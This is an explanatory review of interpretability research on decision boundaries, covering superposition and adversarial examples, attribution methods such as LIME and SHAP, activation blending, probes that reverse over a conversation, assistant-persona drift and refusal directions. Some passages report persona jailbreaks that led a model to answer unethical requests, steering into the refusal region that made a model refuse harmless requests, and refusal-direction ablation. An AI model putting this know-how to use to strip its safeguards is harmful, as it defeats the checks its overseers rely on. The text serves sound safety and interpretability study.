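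A rival account starts from *superposition*. Here "feature" means a concept that the network represents, not a part of the input. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap. When it reads off feature j along its direction vⱼ, the result is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all other features i

where a is how active each feature is. The sum is *interference*. It is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading for the target by 0.5. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in small networks.

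Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in linear networks. Each network compressed its input through a layer with a third as many dimensions as classes, then had to identify the class with the most evidence. The attacks that PGD found closely matched the best attack calculated from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best attack on a linear network is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD should find it whatever the reason for the network's sensitivity.

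Their other tests bear more directly on interference. When they kept one class's direction at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not affect that class's inputs. Attacks also transferred between networks that arranged their features similarly. The transfer rate was 98 per cent when strong correlations in the training data forced similar arrangements, and 5 per cent when the inputs were independent. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, but a network of that size can compute the rule exactly, and an exact classifier has no adversarial examples by definition.

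Stevinson and colleagues then attacked image classifiers. They measured how each attack changed the scores of bystander classes (neither the original class nor the target) and compared this with the changes that the overlaps would predict. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, depended heavily on the number of dimensions before the final layer:

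| Dimensions | Accuracy on ordinary images | Correlation with predicted changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.16 |

The correlation is strongest in the least accurate network. Some of it is unavoidable, because ten scores computed from two numbers can't vary independently. Networks without a forced bottleneck showed the pattern too, but mainly under strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that this analysis concerns overlaps in the final layer, not features recovered from earlier layers.

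Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, the number of features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They could not change superposition directly in the image classifier ResNet18, so they counted active sparse autoencoder latents instead. In the network's last stage, PGD attacks raised the average count from 126 to 351, while single-step attacks raised it only to 128. The increase is consistent with interference between features, but attacked images may activate more latents simply because they are unlike ordinary ones.

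As Stevinson and colleagues note, these experiments show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. If interference does cause a change of label, a full explanation of the change would name many concepts, most of them unrelated to either class. The explanation would therefore have to be long near a boundary, at least when an attacker has chosen how the input crosses it.

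### How attribution methods compute their scores

When LIME fits its linear formula to continuous data, it can weight each altered copy of the input by exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The version for tables is often less local. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* that this version gives more weight to copies that keep more of the original values, but ignores how far the replacements are from the originals.

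SHAP uses *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. Every feature of the input starts out unknown, and the features are revealed one at a time. A feature's attribution is the average change in the expected output when it is revealed, over all possible orders. Unknown features take values from a reference set, usually the whole dataset. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the reference set. Trying every order takes too long with many features, so the common KernelSHAP method samples some combinations of features and fits a weighted linear formula to them.

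Gradient methods need access to the model's internals, or at least its derivatives. A *saliency map* is the gradient of the score with respect to each input. *Smooth gradients* average the gradient over noisy copies of the input. *Integrated gradients* average it along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input, and multiply the result by the difference between the two. Wang and colleagues show that changing the baseline from black to white can change which parts of a photograph of a dog are credited for the score.

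The worked example of refusal, with the score s = 8h − 6hc − 3, shows how much the methods can differ. For the borderline request (h = 0.8, c = 0.6), the gradient is 4.4 for harmfulness and −4.8 for context. Integrated gradients from the baseline h = 0, c = 0 give 4.96 and −1.44, and SHAP gives the same values if that baseline is its only reference. Context therefore matters slightly more than harmfulness according to the gradient, but less than a third as much according to the other two methods. Both results are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of small changes to this request, while the other two methods divide up the whole difference in score between this request and a harmless one without context.

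For the plainly harmful request (h = 1, c = 0), SHAP gives context an attribution of zero because c is already at its reference value. This attribution does not show whether adding context could change the outcome.

### A wrong sign beside a boundary

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate the importance of the neighbourhood with a two-feature model. Its output is 2x₂² if x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. With x₂ fixed at 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x₁ rises past the boundary at 0. One would expect an explanation to give x₁ more importance close to the boundary, where a small change in x₁ reverses the sign of the output.

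If both features in the reference set follow a standard normal distribution, SHAP gives x₁ an attribution of 3.75 everywhere on the right and −3.75 everywhere on the left. An input at x₁ = 0.01 therefore gets the same explanation as one at x₁ = 3. LIME also gave constant attributions on each side.

A linear formula fitted to nearby points has a different problem. On the left of the boundary, raising x₂ lowers the output, with a slope of −4 at x₂ = 2. On the right, the slope is +8. If a share p of the fitted points falls on the right, the formula's weight for x₂ is about

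8p − 4(1 − p) = 12p − 4

This is positive when p exceeds one third. The explanation for an input just left of the boundary therefore shows x₂ raising the output, although increasing x₂ actually lowers it. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues observed the wrong sign for x₁ between −0.4 and 0.

A smaller neighbourhood reduces the error but never removes it. If the sampled points follow a normal distribution centred on the input, the attribution has the wrong sign for any input on the left within 0.43 standard deviations of the boundary. This happens even though the model is simple. It outputs 2x₂² on the right and −x₂² on the left, and neither formula applies on the other side.

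As a remedy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to reference points close to the input. Its attribution for x₁ shrinks as the input moves away from the boundary, and the method depends less on unrealistic combinations of values. In one test, a classifier predicted reoffending from race alone for realistic records, but from an unrelated column for unrealistic ones. This misled Neighbourhood SHAP less than KernelSHAP, which mixes values from very different people. However, users must choose the size of the neighbourhood, since the attributions vary more when few data points are nearby and shrink to zero as the neighbourhood does.

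### When the explanation changes but the prediction does not

In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that small changes to an image can greatly alter its feature attributions without changing the predicted label. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, published the same year, Dombrowski and colleagues attributed such effects to curvature.

When a score has high curvature, a small change to the input can change the gradient a lot while barely changing the score. For example, let s = u + 50v². At v = 0, the gradient is 1 for u and 0 for v, so v appears irrelevant. Raising v to 0.02 adds only 0.02 to the score but raises the gradient for v to 2, which makes v appear twice as important as u. More generally, a small step at right angles to the gradient changes the score only in proportion to the square of the step, while the gradient changes in direct proportion to the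 step.

The same thing happens at every value of u, so an explanation can be fragile however far the input is from the decision boundary. Each gradient is accurate at the point where it was computed, and the mistake is using it to explain the other point.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, distinguish unstable gradients from adversarial examples. A steep but constant gradient makes attacks easy while leaving the explanation stable. In a ReLU network, the gradient can change only at the edge of a linear region. They calculate the distance from an input to the nearest edge as the smallest value of |z|/‖∇z‖ over all neurons, where z is a neuron's total before the ReLU and ‖∇z‖ is the length of its gradient.

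The neurons in the earlier network ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) switch at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 0.9 and 0.1 away from x = 0.9. The explanation "the output rises with x" therefore holds for any change in x smaller than 0.1. Just past x = 1, the output falls. Unlike this calculation, certified robustness guarantees that the prediction stays the same, but not that the explanation still holds.

Lee and colleagues propose training networks to enlarge these distances. Another option is to smooth the network by replacing each ReLU with softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which rounds off the ReLU's corner. A lower β makes the curve gentler. However, an explanation of the smoothed network describes the original only to the extent that the two behave alike.

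### Gradients that match the boundary

Wang and colleagues argue that an explanation of a classification should describe the nearby decision boundary. At any point on a smooth boundary, the perpendicular direction (the *normal*) shows how strongly each input feature, relative to the others, affects which side a point falls on. They prove that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradient at an input differs from the normal at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the input's distance from that point.

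The guarantee becomes tighter as the input approaches the boundary, which counts against the idea that explanations get worse there. In the worked example, the gradient gives context about 1.1 times the weight of harmfulness, both at the borderline request and at the nearest boundary point. At the plainly harmful request, the ratio is 0.75, but at its nearest boundary point it is only 0.41, so the gradient at the request itself overstates how much context matters where the outcome changes.

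Wang and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples reduced the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find. For a standard ResNet50 classifier of ImageNet photographs, the average difference was 8.48. With adversarial training, it fell to between 0.41 and 2.25, depending on the type of attack used in training. Part of the drop may be due to both gradients getting shorter, which would also reduce the difference between them.

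For networks without robust training, they propose integrating the gradient from the nearest boundary point instead of from a black image. They judged the results by how much of the attribution fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object:

| Method | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image | 47% | 60% |
| Gradient at the nearest boundary point | 47% | 60% |
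| Integrated gradients, usual baseline | 50% | 65% |
| Integrated gradients from the boundary | 54% | 74% |
| Smooth gradients | 55% | 62% |

Using a single boundary point gave no improvement over the ordinary gradient. Wang and colleagues conclude that one piece of the boundary may be too little to capture the relevant features, which suggests that explanations of image classifiers need to cover several pieces. However, the test gives higher scores to attributions that fall where a person would expect them, so an accurate attribution would score badly if the network recognised boats by the water around them. Robust training also produces a different network, so its clearer attributions do not explain the original network's decisions.

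### Surrogates fitted to the boundary

A *surrogate* is a simple model that stands in for a complicated one. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) argues that a surrogate should reproduce a classifier's boundary, not its probabilities. Someone refused a mortgage cares more about what would have changed the decision than about lowering their estimated risk from 0.62 to 0.61.

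Their method draws lines from the input to the nearest training examples of the other class. It finds where each line crosses the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the interval, then fits a linear classifier around the closest crossing. They tested an image version on artificial pictures of flowers, labelled by a rule they had written. A flower belonged to class A if the average of its petal length, petal width and colour value was below about 0.5, and the average of its petal length, petal width and sepal length was above about 0.4. The method recovered the correct weights with high accuracy.

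The flower rule also shows why an explanation has to specify which boundary it describes. A flower can leave class A across one boundary if its petals get longer, and across the other if they get shorter. "Longer petals favour class A" is therefore true only near the second boundary, even though both boundaries are flat.

*ABLE* fits a linear classifier to pairs of points that it finds with adversarial attacks. It adds noise to the input to create up to 150 neighbours, attacks each one until its label changes, and then attacks the result until the label changes back. The results of the two attacks form a pair. The paper tested this on 18 neural networks for tabular data, such as credit records and medical measurements. It measured fidelity by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

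The best version of *ABLE* had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. Some version of *ABLE* scored highest on 16 of the 18 networks. The other two used the TabNet design, where attacks may have had difficulty finding the nearest boundary. *ABLE*'s explanations were also slightly more stable than LIME's. When a little noise changed the input, the overlap between the original and new lists of the five most important features averaged 0.932 for the most stable version of *ABLE* and 0.878 for LIME.

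These scores suggest that boundaries in tabular data are often close to flat over short distances, so a short explanation can work well near them. But the comparison with LIME is uneven because the paper evaluated each method on points from that method's own neighbourhood. R² also makes small errors look large where the output hardly varies. Predictions that are off by half a percentage point can have an R² near zero if the true probabilities differ by no more than that.

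An adversarial attack may cross the boundary at an unrealistic input, such as a credit record with an impossible combination of values. Searching along lines between real examples, as Vlassopoulos and colleagues do, reduces this risk but may miss a closer part of the boundary.

### Stability against sensitivity

If an explanation changes between similar inputs, one can keep only the parts that stay the same. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called LINEX. In its simplest form, LINEX draws two samples from the neighbourhood of an input and fits a linear formula to each. It sets a feature's weight to zero if the two fitted weights have opposite signs, and otherwise uses the one closer to zero.

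On a dataset of iris measurements, this lowered the average difference between the explanations of neighbouring flowers from 0.319 with LIME to 0.044, without reducing fidelity. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the explanations were again more stable than those of the LIME variant MeLIME, but the average error in reproducing the classifier's output rose from 0.001 to 0.100.

Near a boundary, the unstable feature may be the one that decides the outcome. Dhurandhar and colleagues show this with six Fashion-MNIST images that appear to lie close to class boundaries. They blanked out the 15 per cent of pixels that MeLIME and LINEX each ranked as most important. Blanking MeLIME's pixels changed the label of all six images, for example from dress to trousers and from sneaker to sandal, while blanking LINEX's changed none. The researchers picked these images to illustrate a limitation,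 so the images don't show how often it occurs. Across the whole dataset, blanking LINEX's pixels changed more labels than blanking MeLIME's.

The two-feature model shows how the trade-off arises. By the earlier calculation, at x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = 2, a linear formula fitted with a neighbourhood of standard deviation 0.25 gives x₂ a weight of about −1.5, while one fitted with a standard deviation of 1 gives it about +1.0. LINEX would return zero. That avoids giving advice in the wrong direction, but it also hides a feature whose true slope at that input is −4. A high stability score can therefore mean either that the model behaves consistently or that the explanation has left out the inconsistent part. Measuring whether the explanation predicts changes of outcome would distinguish the two cases.

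### From images and tables to language models

The experiments above included no large language model. Dhurandhar and colleagues explained a film review classifier, but it was a naive Bayes model, which treats each word as separate evidence, and it was right only 75 per cent of the time. *ABLE* leaves text to future work.

Some of the theory should still apply to a language model's activations, which are continuous and have many dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B has to score more than 128,000 tokens using a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for different tokens must overlap. Small changes to every activation could add up, as small changes to pixels do. But replacing a word in a prompt changes many activations at once, by amounts the user does not choose. How easily an attacker can flip an image's label is therefore weak evidence of how easily a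 rewording can turn a refusal into an answer.

Perturbing text can also change its meaning. Researchers who attack an image classifier keep the changes so small that the correct label stays the same, but deleting one word from a request can make it more dangerous or turn it into nonsense. If the model's response then changes, the model may be responding correctly to a different request. An attribution based on such deletions would mix the model's sensitivity to wording with its sensitivity to harm.

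The choice of neighbourhood can cause the same errors with any type of input. A LIME-style explanation of a chat model's refusals, for example, could miss the boundary or average two patterns of behaviour into one that describes neither side. Reporting the share of altered prompts that changed the outcome would help readers spot both problems, as would fitting the two sides separately and comparing the weights.

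## Changes of topic and context inside language models

Experiments that blend the activations of two prompts suggest that a language model's behaviour is often much simpler than the structure of its linear regions. Simple explanations are less reliable across a conversation, where an internal direction that separates true answers from false ones can reverse, so that true answers fall on the side where false ones used to be.

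### Blending two prompts

The experiment in which Janiak and colleagues found stable regions works as follows:

1. Run the model on two prompts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in".
2. Record the activation at the last token after the first layer. Call it A for the first prompt and B for the second.
3. Run the first prompt again with A + α(B − A) in place of A, for 50 values of α from 0 to 1.
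4. Measure how far the final layer's activation moves from its original value, as a share of the movement at α = 1.

In Qwen2-0.5B, three pairs of dissimilar prompts each gave two plateaus with a jump between them. Three pairs of similar prompts, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts probably share a stable region. The lines are weak evidence for this because they show only shares of the total movement and not its size. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they distinguish more finely between similar prompts.

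The evidence for the jump itself is stronger. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, the jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. Two-dimensional slices through the activations of OLMo-7B show how the jump develops. Early in training, the output changes gradually across the slice. Later, distinct regions appear, their edges sharpen, and some seem to split.

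Hundreds or thousands of internal gates switch sign along such a path. This is an undercount, because Janiak and colleagues compared only the two ends of the blend in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, which leaves out the other layers and any gate that switched twice. A list of the linear formulas along the path would therefore be very long, but a short description fits the behaviour well: the model gives the first prompt's output up to a certain point and the second's after it. This description does not explain why the jump happens at that point.

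The main experiments blended activations only after the first layer. Blending after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### The edges of plateaus

Later work did find plateaus in a Gemma model. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B and five other models of up to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and recorded the angle at which the effect on a late layer passed a threshold. The earlier exception may therefore be due to the method or the particular Gemma model.

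Some of the directions stood for concepts. The direction for gender, for example, came from pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also rotated activations towards mixtures of two directions. Suppose that the plateau ends at a distance s₁ along one direction alone and s₂ along the other. For a mixture with components x and y, they found that it ends roughly where

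(x/s₁)^p + (y/s₂)^p = 1

If p is 2, the edge is an ellipse, and neither direction is special. For random directions p was about 2, but for concepts it was about 2.3. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B it was 2.4, which means that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be about 6 per cent larger than either one alone to end the plateau. A short formula with three numbers can therefore describe the edge of a plateau. But each fit used the median response over 30 very short prompts, so it describes a typical edge and may be wrong for any particular prompt.

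The value of p fits a theory about why plateaus exist. A network that stores many features in superposition has to suppress interference between them while letting real features through, so it should resist mixtures more than pure features. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a related effect. When the experimenters added a vector to a model's activations, later layers gradually removed it, and its component along the original direction shrank exponentially.

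In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested whether the borders also appear between artificial activations. They moved along a circle through two activations and measured how fast the output changed. Between two activations from real text, the speed rose to a peak, which they call a barrier. Artificial activations with similar overall statistics generally had no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Experiments with artificial activations could therefore miss borders that matter for real prompts.

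Finlayson and colleagues also found separate regions for refusal and compliance along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Pushing the activation of just one token into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request. In some of their experiments they removed all of the prompt except a start marker, which isolates the geometry but leaves out the effects of context.

### Changes of topic and uncertain prompts

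Blending forces a model from one output to another, but models also change topic on their own. When a model lists animals, for example, it tends to name several of one kind before moving on to another. Leckie (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, found that middle-layer activations linked to a category label, such as "water", rose before the model switched to that category. Steering along the corresponding activation directions made switches more or less frequent. In this task, a single nameable concept helps to explain a change of topic, and an observer can use its activation to anticipate the switch.

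Some real prompts seem to lie on a border. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) examined questions with false premises, where repeated samples from the same prompt could end in either a correct or a made-up answer. The paper grouped prompts by their activations before the first word of the reply. One group contained 12 of the 13 false-premise prompts that produced both kinds of answer. Its average rate of made-up answers was 46 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in a group of factual prompts and 9 per cent in a group of arithmetic prompts. The activations mostly reflected the kind of prompt and did little to separate prompts within a group. A false premise therefore explains why the outcome is uncertain, but does not predict whether the answer will be correct or made up.

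### Boundaries learned from examples in a prompt

A model can learn a new task from a few solved examples in its prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Nguyen and Grover, 2024) used this method to map decision boundaries. Each prompt listed points as pairs of numbers with labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", then asked for the label of a new point. Each map took 2,500 queries, one for every point on a 50-by-50 grid. The models included GPT-4o and several open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters.

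In the simplest task, a straight line could separate the two classes. Conventional classifiers drew smooth boundaries, but the language models' boundaries were ragged, with patches of one label inside the area of the other. The models' accuracy on 100 held-out points still rose as the prompt included more examples. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, it rose about as fast as it did for two conventional classifiers.

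The model can have both high accuracy and a ragged map because the test points came from the same clusters as the examples, while the grid also covered the space around and between those clusters. The explanation "the model separates the classes with a line" would fit the test points well but fail at many places on the grid. An auditor who checked it only on typical inputs would miss those failures.

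Zhao and colleagues tried many ways of changing the boundary:

- **Changes that moved it:** shuffling the same 32 examples, choosing different label names, and storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 8. The coarser weights mainly flipped points where the model had been close to 50 per cent.
- **Changes that did not make it smooth:** using a larger model, adding more examples, and training the model further on the examples in the prompt.
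- **Changes that made it smoother:** training on 1,000 artificial classification tasks, and adding labelled examples at the points where the model was least certain.

The training worked better on the early or middle layers than on the output layer alone. Training only on straight-line tasks also smoothed the boundaries in curved tasks and in tasks with three or four classes. This suggests that some of the raggedness comes from how models process pairs of numbers. If so, that part would not carry over to ordinary requests. Zhao and colleagues also found irregular boundaries in text classification, but they had first compressed each text to two coordinates, so the models again received only numbers.

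The effect of shuffling is harder to dismiss, because if the order of the examples can change a label, any explanation that ignores the order will be wrong for at least one arrangement.

### Ties between whole replies

A chat model's reply is usually much longer than one label. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, therefore define a boundary between whole replies. A prompt lies on it if the model's two likeliest replies have the same probability. For any prompt, the *decision potential* is

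Φ = (log P₁ − log P₂)²

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of those two replies. The potential is zero on the boundary. Nobody can list every possible reply, so Liang and colleagues sample K replies and use the two likeliest in the sample.

The estimates are imprecise near the boundary, where precision matters most. In about 90 per cent of cases, an estimate from 10,000 samples differed by less than 64 from one based on 20,000 samples. If the true potential is zero, the two replies are equally likely, but an estimate of 64 would make one look about 3,000 (e⁸) times as likely as the other.

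The paper's main error bound is also wrong as stated. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, but leaves out the chance that the sample misses the second most likely reply. Suppose that one reply has a probability of one half, another has a probability of one in a million, and about five billion others each have a probability of one in ten billion. Ten thousand samples will very probably miss the second reply, and the estimate will then be about 499 instead of 172. Yet according to the theorem, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the error is below 15. A second theorem does include the chance of missing the reply. It also shows why the method works poorly on long replies, where even the most likely wording can have an extremely low probability.

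Two replies can also tie when they express the same behaviour. If the two likeliest replies are "I can't help with that" and "I cannot help with that", the potential may be zero although the model always refuses. One of the paper's main results is that, after safety training, models had a flatter surface with lower potentials on harmful prompts. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign of broad regions that favour refusal. But a low potential only means that the top two replies are about equally likely, so the model could equally be split between refusing and complying. To find the refusal boundary, one would have to add up the probabilities of all refusals, which is again the refusal probability.

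The method's advantage is that researchers do not have to choose the possible outcomes in advance. It could help find prompts where a model's output is undecided in some way, and a person could then check whether the competing replies differ in substance.

### Representations that reverse during a conversation

A conversation can change how a model represents a question even when the question's wording stays the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this in Gemma 3 27B for *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They showed the model general yes/no questions with both possible answers, and trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones. They put some of the training questions after an instruction to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, to try to stop the probe from simply tracking which answer the model would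 give.

They then replayed a conversation that the model had not written and added new questions at the end. In one conversation, a chatbot discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe still separated true from false answers to general questions, but for questions about the conversation's topic, it rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

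The accuracy of the model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

People disagree about the right answers to some questions about machine consciousness, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

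Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change with the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two chatbots, the probe's readings flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations. When the chakras conversation ended with the chatbot criticising its own earlier replies, the readings moved much of the way back. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

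The probe is a simple explanation that works in one context but not in another. The failure is fairly simple in these examples, since the probe's reading reverses for the topic under discussion and stays much the same for other topics. An auditor who knew which topics had reversed could correct for it, but this is difficult to know in advance.

Steering was less predictable. Without a prior conversation, pushing the activations along a "yes" direction before the answer made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "yes" less likely on questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it worked roughly as before. An intervention that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. Their main probe also read activations after the answer had appeared, so its results do not show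 that the representation caused the answer.

### Drift away from the assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a single number to track the role a model plays. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while the models played characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, from a list of 275. The number is the position of a model's activations along an axis that runs from the average for these characters to the average for the model's usual assistant persona.

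For each of four subjects, another AI model then played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis while helping with code and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The user's latest message predicted much of the model's position on the axis (R² = 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change since the previous reply (R² = 0.10). The R² for the change would be this low even if the latest message fully determined the position, provided that successive positions had a correlation of 0.8.

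These results seem to conflict with the finding that earlier turns can reverse a representation. But Lu and colleagues note that in a natural conversation, the latest message also carries information about what came before. Lampinen and colleagues asked the same questions after different conversations, which is a better test of whether the earlier turns matter.

Drift also makes harmful answers more likely. Lu and colleagues combined 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions, and followed each of the 2,750 exchanges with 440 harmful requests. The model's position after the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in that rate between first turns. The model gave more harmful answers as a "demon" than as an "angel", even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant persona.

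In one conversation, the model was near a boundary. After a jailbreak prompt cast Qwen as a broker who arranges insider trading, it consistently answered unethical questions. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, and the activations returned to the assistant range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. The activations' position on the axis helps explain why Qwen started refusing again, but not why it refused in some runs and not others.

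Lu and colleagues limited the drift by setting a minimum position on the axis. If the minimum is 5 and an activation is at 3, the method adds 2, while activations above 5 stay as they are. This cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Position on the axis therefore affects these answers, although many harmful ones remained. The conversations used simulated users, and none of the models was a frontier model.

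### A formula for sudden switches

A sudden switch in behaviour does not need a complicated cause. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied models that adopt a persona after seeing examples of its answers. They treat each example as evidence for the persona and steering as a change in the starting odds. Their formula is

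log-odds of a persona answer = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and b is the starting log-odds. The number a sets the effect of steering, while γ and α set how much the examples count and how quickly their effect diminishes. The switch comes where the log-odds are zero:

N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

For example, suppose that a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the probability of a persona answer is 12 per cent after 4 examples, 50 per cent after 16 and 88 per cent after 36. Steering with m = 1 reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50 per cent from 16 to 9. The same formula applies on both sides of the boundary, and the probability changes fastest near the middle because the logistic curve is steepest there. If a model works this way, explanations do not need to be longer near the boundary.

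Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and used 29 steering strengths, which gave 725 average probabilities for each persona and model. They fitted the four parameters to part of these data and predicted the rest. The correlations between predicted and actual values were high:

| Model | Probability of a persona answer | Switch point N* |
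|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation for the probabilities was also 0.98. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.96 for a task with swapped sentiment labels and 0.87 for traits that the model showed readily from the start.

Each test left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths and kept the rest of the data for the same persona, so the formula mostly had to fill a small gap. It was not tested on new personas or conversations. Bigelow and colleagues refitted all four parameters for every combination of model and dataset. The correlation for N* can also be high despite systematic errors. For example, predictions that were always twice the actual value would have a correlation of 1.

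The formula predicts averages over 100 random sequences of examples, and Bigelow and colleagues report that it fits averages better than it fits raw data. If each sequence switched abruptly at a different point, the average could still be a smooth curve. Since the order of examples can move a boundary, a single conversation might switch well before or after the predicted point.

Two of the formula's assumptions also conflict with the results from conversations. The formula assumes that steering has the same effect on the log-odds in every context, but after the chakras conversation steering had the opposite effect. Even in the persona experiments, the effect did not stay constant under strong steering, which pushed the answers towards chance. The formula also adds up evidence regardless of order, but in the argument between two chatbots, the readings followed whichever side the model was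 currently playing, and a single turn of self-criticism undid much of the effect of a long conversation. This comparison is indirect because one study measured answers and the other mainly measured representations, but it suggests that the formula works best when all the examples point the same way.

A fair test would be to fit the formula to the first few turns of a new conversation and then predict when the behaviour will switch. Small errors in the fit could shift the predicted switch considerably. In the numerical example, changing α from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it from 16 examples to 10.

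## Experiments that change the refusal direction

In 2024, experiments on open chat models suggested that a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses a request. Later experiments found many such directions, as well as kinds of refusal that the original direction barely affects. Most of these findings are compatible, because an intervention can move a model's response across the boundary between refusing and complying without showing where that boundary lies or why a given prompt falls on one side.

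### Computing and applying the direction

Let x(p) be the activation that a model computes for prompt p at a chosen layer and token position. Take m harmful prompts p₁ to pₘ and n harmless prompts q₁ to qₙ. The *difference in means* is

r = (1/m) Σ x(pᵢ) − (1/n) Σ x(qᵢ)

If u is r divided by its length, steering with strength α gives x′ = x + αu, and ablation gives x′ = x − (u·x)u.

Researchers still use these formulas, but not always to contrast the same kinds of prompts. Arditi et al. (2024) compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not. The two contrasts differ whenever a model refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one.

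A contrast between clear cases samples the two sides of the boundary but not the boundary itself. Suppose harmless prompts average 0 along u and harmful prompts average 10. Steering with α = 10 moves a typical harmless prompt to the harmful average. The model will then refuse whether its threshold is at 2 or at 8, so the experiment can succeed without showing where the threshold is.

### The single-direction result

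Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction for 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful instructions from safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They computed a candidate direction for each layer and token position, then used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose the candidate that changed refusal most effectively while changing other behaviour little. The method therefore selects directions for control and does not test whether they also explain refusal.

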